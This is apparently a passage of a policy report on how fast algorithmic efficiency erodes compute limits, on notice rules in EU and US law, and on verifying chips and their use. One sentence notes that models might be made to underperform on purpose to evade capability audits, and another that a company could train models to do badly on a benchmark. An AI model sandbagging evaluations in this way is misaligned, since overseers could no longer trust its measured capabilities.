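**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

Here k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models:

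exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the result a lot. Each family contains only four models. The first two give gains of 5 and 4 times a year, the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. The formula also assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale, which they say they lacked the data to test.

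MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler calculation and reaches a higher figure. It measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with record-low compute. The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. Its final estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold per year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

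The slopes at individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so the method is noisy. One critic suspected that the result depended on models such as xAI's Grok 3, which used a lot of compute inefficiently and so made later models look efficient by comparison. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks.

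The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two Qwen models. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older one and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it was more expensive to run because it produced much more text to reach its answers.

Newer publications have not narrowed the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a study from 2024, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three figures that all lie between about 3 and 4. These agree less than they seem to, because one is the historical estimate for pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of running models.

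| Source | What it covers | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | About 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | About 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | Regression on 809 models | About 3.5, converted from 7.5 over some 19 months |
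| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | Many benchmarks on one scale | About 6 (range 1–50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | One author's judgement | About 10 (80% interval 2–50) |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | Records for least compute | 16 to 60 |

### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because of what a model trained with that much compute can do today. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for the same capability after n years is:

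**10²⁶ / rⁿ**

Today such a run would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The chips would draw about 32 megawatts, well above the 10-megawatt threshold for reliable satellite detection.

| Gain per year | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run after two years | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 13 months |
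| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 890 | 8 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 130 | 5 months |

On these assumptions, the run would shrink to 16 H100s, the monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft treaty, in about seven years at the lowest rate and under three at the highest. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and that dangerous training would eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. Governments would need to know the rate to lower the limit on schedule. If they assumed a gain of 3 times a year and the true figure was 16, their revised limit after two years would be 28 times too high.

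The constant rate in the table is a simplification. If many methods work best at large scale, gains should become harder to find as the required run gets smaller, and the erosion would slow. But distillation could speed up the erosion wherever a party can obtain a stronger model's outputs.

The catch-up rate is the right one for judging a fixed limit, because the danger is that others will reproduce a known capability with less compute. For the most advanced models, hardware has mattered more than software. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold from the top models at the start of their study period to those at the end. Chip declarations would have captured most of that advance. But their data end in March 2025, and models have since improved without much extra training compute, so the same proportions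 may not hold today.

### How little compute the research needs

A party could also develop these methods with little hardware. Scher notes that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than 8 H100s, based on *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations and went to the original paper for each to estimate the compute used in its experiments and record the speed of the hardware.

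| Innovation | What it changed | Compute used | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.09 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Division of a training run among many chips | Negligible | About 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling (2022) | Balance between model size and data | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | Not reported |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Use of the chip's memory | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.6 |
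| FP8-LM (2023) | Training with 8-bit numbers | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 16 |

Nine of the 36 used negligible compute. Most of these rearranged calculations without changing the result, so their inventors could show that the methods worked without training whole models. Some, such as PTD-P, still needed hundreds of chips for a short test. A limit on the number of chips could have stopped such work, but a limit on total FLOP would hardly have affected it.

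Barnett estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations in the catalogue under a cap of 8 H100s, although the catalogue gives the hardware for only 23 of them. A cap on total compute, set at the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half.

The published record probably understates how much compute the research used. Papers rarely include failed experiments, and the catalogue leaves out later tests at larger scale and anything companies kept secret. Researchers under a cap, however, would use their compute more carefully. Barnett also found that, among new methods that used a significant amount of compute, the amount was growing 2.5-fold each year. If the trends continue, the median in 2028 will be 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that level might slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below the resources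 used to train frontier models in 2025.

Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change to how a program splits text into pieces. Weighting them by their effect makes the problem worse for a verifier, because the Transformer produced by far the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, yet its original experiments took little compute. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation could supply the compute for all of them in under two hours. Chinchilla scaling, the other large-scale gain, took about 2,600 times as much compute.

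Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could slow progress substantially, because the benefits of some methods appear only in large runs. This is compatible with Barnett's result, because a small team that invents such a method on a few chips still needs a large cluster to get the method's full benefit.

### Whether AI is speeding up the research

Efficiency could improve faster than any of these past rates if AI systems now do a growing share of the research. AI companies report that their researchers work faster with AI, but each company publishes different statistics, and there is no agreed measure of how much of the work AI has taken over (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

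Tadepalli models the conditions under which AI research would keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. AI would have to take over more kinds of research task quickly enough, and each chip would have to produce enough additional research as efficiency improved. The model expresses both conditions as rates of return that must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is estimated at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are only slightly stronger evidence for acceleration than for slowdown. Research accelerates in 49% of simulations that vary all the inputs.

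The result is a conditional forecast and does not establish that an acceleration has begun. The model does not account for possible slowdowns from a shortage of compute for training or experiments. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. This rate therefore matters most to the forecast. It is also the quantity a verifier would most like to see declared, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

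An outsider could look for acceleration in public benchmark results. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and found that they could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. But when the simulated pace had not changed, their test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. When they applied the test to real models, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold from about April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold. Even a correct alarm would not identify the cause, since larger training runs, better methods and AI-assisted research all raise benchmark scores.

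Faster research might also take time to have an effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that if new methods help only in large runs, even a sudden leap in their quality would not deliver unlimited advances until developers had the compute to use them. In that case, hardware declarations would still give some warning, but they would give much less if researchers found methods that worked well on existing clusters.

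### No agreed unit for a software change

Parties have no agreed unit for declaring software improvements to a verifier. Unlike the separative work unit in uranium enrichment, a compute-equivalent gain has no fixed value until the parties agree on what to compare.

In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the measured growth in efficiency depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a company builds a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text. Their efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2, a yearly growth rate of zero, but their gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. The company could truthfully report either growth rate.

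A company also has no single level of efficiency that it could declare for all its work. After accounting for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, and a 186-fold difference in mathematics. A declaration would therefore have to describe the method used to train a particular model.

The parties could settle these matters by agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for warheads. They would need to agree on a reference method, a benchmark, a scale of compute, and rules for distillation and later training stages. The benchmark would not stay useful for long, because models often master a new one within a few years or even months. A company could also train its models to do badly or well on it.

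Checking the figure at full scale would also take a lot of compute. If a company claimed that a new method tripled the efficiency of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, a direct test would take another 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about ten days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, even if the older model existed for comparison. A test on a small model would use less compute but could miss most of the gain, as it would have with the Transformer.

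## What advance notice would contain and when it would be due

The main European and American laws on frontier AI require companies to report when a training run is large enough or when they release a model, but none requires notice of a better training method. A scheme that did would have to define what event triggers a notice, how long a party must wait before the change takes effect, and what information the recipient gets. Negotiators could settle these terms fairly easily for a new hall of chips. Software is harder because a party can start using a new method before anyone has had time to write the notice.

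### The parts of a notice

Each party would first declare what it has on an agreed starting date, as a baseline. For chips, the baseline would list types, numbers and addresses. For software, it would record current utilisation and number format, along with a reference training method and its score on an agreed benchmark. The party would have to keep the reference method working for later comparisons.

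Each later notice needs a trigger, which is the event that makes it due, and a lead time, which is the interval before the change takes effect. The parties would also agree on its contents, its recipient and a duty to update it. Suppose that a party is about to build a hall for 20,000 chips, and that its researchers have found a method that triples algorithmic efficiency. Its two notices might look like this:

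| Part | New hall | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Chip order, start of construction or delivery | Test result above an agreed multiple, or first use in a large run |
| Lead time | Months, because construction takes that long | None, unless the party agrees to wait |
| Contents | Number and type of chips, address, power supply, opening date | Size of the gain, how the party measured it, which runs will use it |
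| Update | Delays, or a change in the number or type of chips | A different gain at full scale |

Outsiders could eventually use satellite images and permits to work out much of what the notice about the data hall contains, so the party loses little by sending it. A notice detailed enough to check a software improvement would reveal the method, and the recipient could copy it. If the party gave only the size of the gain, the verifier would have almost nothing to check. Even that figure could help a rival, who would learn that a threefold gain is possible.

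Secrecy matters more as declarations become more detailed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide figures on AI progress, so publishing them would do little to shift the balance between the two countries. They make an exception for specific breakthroughs that foreign companies may not know about. They also oppose legally requiring companies to publish this kind of information and would let them decide. On that view, a party might agree to declare a yearly rate of improvement but would resist describing the method behind it.

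Who should receive the notice depends on its purpose. A national regulator can fine a company that reports late, but a report to that regulator does nothing to reassure a rival state. To reassure that state, the notice has to go to its government or a joint body, and national law has to require companies to supply the information.

### Four possible triggers

New hardware is the easiest trigger to define, because chips arrive at a particular place on a particular date. Notice could be due when a party orders the chips, starts construction or switches the chips on. An earlier trigger gives more warning but produces some notices for projects that never happen. A hardware trigger would not cover reallocation or either kind of software change.

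The trigger lawmakers have used most is a planned training run above a compute limit. It covers reallocation when a party moves chips into one large run, and it covers higher utilisation and lower precision if the party uses the extra operations to make the run bigger. It misses gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let more and more runs fall below a fixed limit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, notes that these gains also give leading developers better performance from the same resources, so even above the limit, a declared run of familiar size could produce a stronger model than the recipient expects.

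A third option is to require notice when a measured gain in efficiency exceeds a set multiple, such as 2. This is the only trigger aimed directly at algorithmic efficiency. It would have to apply to the total gain since the last notice, because ten improvements of 20% each could combine to multiply efficiency by 6.2 without any one reaching 2. On unchanged chips, a party whose efficiency tripled each year would have to give notice about every seven and a half months. If efficiency grew 60-fold each year, the highest published estimate, notice would be due every two months.

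With this trigger, it is hard to determine when the party knew about a gain, because a small test can understate it, as with the Transformer. A company that didn't want to send a notice could also avoid making the comparison. The parties could prevent this by requiring a comparison every few months, but they would then have a regular report that includes an efficiency figure.

A regular report is due on fixed dates whether or not anything has changed, so nobody has to define a triggering event, and a party gains nothing by postponing a measurement. Its arrival also reveals less, because a rival can infer a discovery from a notice that is sent only after one. But the report covers past changes, so a party can use a new method for the whole interval between reports before the recipient learns of it. The best combination is probably advance notice for hardware and large runs, with a regular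 report for efficiency and for the division of chips between training and other work.

### How much changes while a notice is pending

The Vienna Document's notice period for military exercises, 42 days, is a useful one to test. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, then over a notice period of d days the effective compute available from unchanged chips grows by a factor of:

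**r^(d / 365)**

| Notice period | Growth at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| 42 days | 13% | 23% | 60% |
| 180 days | 72% | 142% | About 650% |

At the two lower rates, the change over 42 days is smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of efficiency, so a six-week notice of a planned run would still describe the run fairly well when it began. This would not be true at a rate of 60 times a year. For a building, a party might give 180 days' notice. The chip count would still be right on opening day, but even at the slowest rate, each chip would contribute 72% more effective compute than it would have when the notice went out.

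These figures assume smooth growth, but a party might make no gains for months and then find a method that suddenly triples its efficiency.

Buildings and large training runs suit advance notice because they already take time to prepare. A large run, for example, must be scheduled and allocated chips in advance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that the time from project start to product release grows significantly with the amount of compute. The biggest projects, which matter most to a verifier, therefore leave the most time for a notice.

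Nobody can schedule a discovery in the same way, and engineers can use one in their next experiment the day they make it. A party can give advance notice of a software improvement only if it agrees to delay using it. A 42-day standstill would keep a company's training six weeks behind its own research, and the company would have to believe that its rivals were waiting too.

One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies a similar idea to models. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. A company's records can show when a training run ended, but a method has no such date because it may begin as a remark in a meeting and improve over dozens of small tests. A software standstill is most practical between the first successful large test and the first full training run, because the party's records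 would at least show the dates of those two events.

### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act already requires something close to advance notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the model's provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself.

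Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, providers should estimate total training compute before they begin, since they plan large runs and set aside compute for them. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should give notice within two weeks. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep monitoring actual and expected compute, including during later training of the same model.

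Suppose a company plans a 90-day run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. On day 20 its engineers raise utilisation to 50%, and the company decides to use the extra speed to train on more text. The new total is:

9 × 10²⁴ × (20 × 0.40 + 70 × 0.50) / (90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run needed no notice when it began, but it needs one by day 34. The duty to update therefore applies to this software change, but only because the change added operations.

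The two weeks are a reporting deadline, and the Act does not require a company to wait before it starts training. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about three days. A company that made its estimate just before such a run could finish training well before the notice was due. For the largest models, which train for months, the notice would usually arrive near the beginning of training.

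Providers describe their training methods mainly when they contest a model's classification by arguing that it poses no systemic risk despite the compute used. The Commission strongly advises them to support the argument with details such as the model's architecture, training techniques and treatment of data, and asks for actual or forecast benchmark results. A provider that doesn't contest the classification can leave this information out of its notice. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

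The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks, to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A review of the compute threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note seen by the news service MLex. But the Commission might raise the threshold, because it reads "high-impact capabilities" as the level of the most advanced models at the time, and that level rises. A verifier worried about a particular dangerous capability needs a threshold that falls as methods improve.

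The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives company documents through a confidential platform. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

### American rules

The United States briefly had a broader reporting requirement. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power. In 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover activities planned for the next six months. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

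Together with that proposal, the order would have combined a hardware trigger, a planned-run trigger and a regular report, which no current law does. It covered plans as well as finished models, which makes sense if, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns, more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet observed. It had no trigger for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

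California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, puts the main reporting duty at the end of development. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks. The revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

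These reports would not help a verifier much with training capacity. A company can develop a better method and use it for months on internal models. It owes no transparency report until it deploys one of those models, and even then the report does not have to describe the method. SB 53 also sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but a gain in efficiency does not count as one. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives those deadlines as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life.

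California's rules are slower to adjust than the EU's because changing the definition of a covered developer requires a new law. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators removed this power and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California model and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

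| Rule | Trigger | When due | Does it cover software changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will | Only if they push a run over the threshold |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Before training; quarterly under the 2024 proposal | Only if they push a run over the threshold |
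| California and New York laws | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Only as part of a deployed model, with no duty to describe the method |

Two federal bills would go further and cover models that companies use internally. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from these models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. That would give the government some warning of faster software progress, because it would learn about a tool that could produce new methods, though not about the methods themselves.

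China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch, according to an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. California's law provides no comparable way to examine software. But the Chinese inspection power applies to public services, so it could miss a method used only on internal models.

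### When companies counted effective compute

Some AI companies once used growth in effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities under their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

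These frameworks counted software gains, which the laws do not, but they set when a company would test its own models, and outsiders received no notice of the increase. The multiple mattered mostly when a company was also adding chips. On unchanged chips, a company whose efficiency tripled each year would take 15 months to reach a fourfold increase, and the three-month schedule would come due five times before then.

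OpenAI and Anthropic no longer use the multiples. OpenAI's 2025 revision tied testing to substantial increases in capability, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite relies on roadmaps and periodic reports about risk. Testing for capability avoids the need to measure efficiency. It also detects software gains of every kind, but only after a company has trained a model that shows them, which is late for someone who wants notice of a change in capacity.

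### A bilateral agreement to declare large runs

War on the Rocks published a fuller design for states in August 2026. In its reference case, the United States and China agree to forbid any training run that uses more than a specified amount of compute on covered chips, unless the party declares the run in advance and allows monitoring.

National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. A technical secretariat run by both states would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something did not match, the secretariat could ask for access under agreed conditions. The two governments would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

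The agreement would be less restrictive than a cap because both sides could keep developing AI. It makes sense only if each government values being warned of the other's moves more than being able to surprise the other. This is plausible if a small lead is unlikely to last and being surprised would force an expensive emergency response. But a government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to announce its next move. The article does not claim that these conditions hold, and it notes that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

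Compute records could also expose secrets. A series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better tools. The article therefore calls for each party to be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on, but describes this safeguard as unproven against a determined state.

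Like any fixed compute limit, this one would weaken as training methods improved. The two states could lower it, but each would have to estimate the other's progress or trust the other's reports.

### A fortnightly report on how companies use their chips

Larsen and Dean take the regular-report approach. Their proposal, published on 17 November 2026, would have AI companies disclose what they use their compute for, perhaps every two weeks. It has four steps:

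1. **Log the work.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the hours used and the type of chip. A research job also carries its owner, its code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer use, the log includes the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed back into training.
2. **Classify it.** AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs according to whether they improve capabilities. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
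3. **Publish the result.** The disclosure gives the shares, the method, the conversion rates between chips, and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as not improving capabilities. Projects that used more compute are more likely to appear in it.
4. **Have it checked.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure, with an error that Larsen and Dean think stronger measures could hold to about 6%.

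In the example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers, and 2% serves customers while also producing training material. Misuse classifiers use 4%, other research uses 4%, and 7% is idle. The 64% and the 2% both contribute to better models, for a total of 66%.

Larsen and Dean would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires a company to publish, and later move it to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reporting. They expect executives who could be punished for a false disclosure to do more internal checking.

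A company that moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to training would have to report the shift within weeks, even if it had bought no chips and planned no single training run above a threshold. None of the laws described above has a comparable way of revealing such a shift. But each report covers the previous two weeks, so the recipient would get no advance warning.

The scheme treats experiments on algorithms and data as capabilities research, so the disclosure also shows how much compute a company uses to look for better methods, but not what it finds. In a company with 100,000 H100s, one percentage point is 1,000 chips, so a project using a handful of chips would not show up in the rounded percentages. The project's code would still be in the database, where an auditor with enough access could look for it.

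The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, from August 2026, adds a way to respond to software gains. It would require companies to devote a minimum share of compute, such as 70%, to outside customers and another, such as 25%, to safety research whose code and results they publish. The government would measure their models' capabilities, including those of internal models, and adjust the minimums. A new method that made models much stronger would show up in those measurements even if the compute shares stayed the same. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might make models underperform on purpose, but thinks auditors could probably detect this.

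### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to notify

The United States and China have begun to discuss notification, but only of incidents. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular exchange, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November.

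By 17 November neither government had said publicly what counts as a reportable incident under the alert system, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Even this agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

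An incident alert concerns something that has already gone wrong. Neither government has publicly proposed using the channel to give notice of new data centres, large training runs or better methods. The closest item on the agenda was an exchange of practices for testing models before release, which Bessent said he expected from the dialogue.

The same channel could carry notices of training runs if both governments wanted them. But at the two governments' September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the obstacle War on the Rocks identified, since a government that hopes to stay ahead has the least to gain from announcing its plans.

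## Checking declared hardware and how it is used

If a party gives notice of a new hall for 20,000 H100-equivalents, a verifier can follow the chips from the factory to the hall and check the declared number at several points. It is much harder to tell what the chips do once they are running. Researchers have tested some promising tools for this, but mostly on a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip).

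### From the factory to the hall

TSMC's production records would cover most new advanced chips. If manufacturers gave each chip a serial number, they could tell the verifier exactly how many they had sold to the declaring party. Public information is much less precise, since the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI did not trace to an owner outnumber those in the declared hall by more than 200 to 1. Even a complete sales record identifies only the buyer, who may resell the chips or install them elsewhere.

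Chips could also help to confirm their own location. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes a check in which a chip exchanges signals with several servers, and the delay shows how far away it could be. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server:

300 km/ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,500 km

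Using several servers narrows the area, but ordinary network delays make the result imprecise, so the check can place a chip in a region, and perhaps a country, but not in a particular hall. The check also relies on a secret key stored in each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and MIRI notes that the designers of current chips did not plan for an attacker with a state's resources.

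Inspectors can establish exactly what hardware is at one site on one day by counting chips, reading serial numbers and looking for tampering. They can also install cameras to show whether any chips are later removed. They don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the 20,000 declared chips were missing or of the wrong type, a random sample of 300 from the declared list would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately because they need no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

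Satellite images can confirm that a hall exists and roughly when its owner finished building it. At about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the declared hall would draw about 20 megawatts, twice the threshold for reliable detection. Its power supply limits how many chips can run at once, but the verifier has to know the type of chip to convert megawatts into computing power. If a newer chip did twice as many operations per watt, a party could replace its old chips and double its capacity to 40,000 H100-equivalents without changing the building or its power supply. Satellite images probably wouldn't show the replacement, but sales records and inspections could.

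### Why MIRI's researchers would track chips

In their MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring both chips and data centres but relying mainly on chips. One reason is distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on the same model. As developers get better at it, many small data centres can do the work of a large one. Under a ban on large training runs, a state that cheated would probably spread the work out this way. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute. If those chips were H100s, the site would draw about 5 megawatts, half the satellite threshold.

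Chips are also closer than data centres to the activity that an agreement would regulate, because many data centres never train AI models. The supply chain for chips is narrow, which makes it easier to monitor. The verifier would first count all the chips, using either declarations and inspections or factory records, and then track each one. Export controls would help by concentrating the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to cooperate. Chips sold before the agreement are the weak point, because a party could leave some of them out of the first count.

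Advance notices should therefore list chips as well as buildings. A party that moved 5,000 chips from one hall to another would report the transfer even though its total had not changed, because otherwise the verifier would lose track of the chips.

### Accounting for chip time

Verifying how many chips a party has does not show how it uses them. To check their use, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, and the verifier checks the register. The operator then shows that too few unverified hours remain for a prohibited run.

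Over 90 days, the chips in the declared hall have:

20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million chip-hours

At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes 6.9 million chip-hours, or 16% of the total. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to confirm how more than 84% of the chip-hours were used. Better software raises that share. At 50% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the run needs only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the share has to exceed 94%. If a new method also tripled algorithmic efficiency, the operator could reach the same capability in 0.9 million chip-hours, and the share would have to be about 98%. A verifier that didn't know about the new software would not know that the share it was confirming had become too low.

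The verifier also needs evidence that the register is true. This can come from recomputation, which means re-running a sample of the recorded work, and from the data that enters and leaves the cluster. Cankaya's MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps, which sit on the cables and compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. It can later choose some at random and require the operator to put the matching data into a sealed facility, which releases only an agreed result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) takes the same approach, which is meant to make it infeasible to sneak the results of undisclosed work out through the tapped cables.

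Cankaya considers totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of compute given to training, too coarse to prevent covert AI development. He wants evidence that identifies every piece of work. Totals are closer to what a verifier wants to know about a declared change in capacity, but the verifier would still need some of the detail behind them to be sure they were right.

### How much a power meter can rule out

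A verifier could also put sensors outside the chips, where the operator's software cannot alter the readings. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter's readings should put an upper limit on how much work a chip has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, to calculate how much undeclared work could go unnoticed. It assumes that the verifier trusts the meter and has already confirmed the declared work.

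The basic relation is:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

Overhead is the power that the chip draws regardless of what it is computing. Verification is difficult because energy per operation varies. On the A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. Even when the verifier knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If the declared work was near the low end of that range, some of the metered energy could have powered other computation.

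The cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to:

**h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26**

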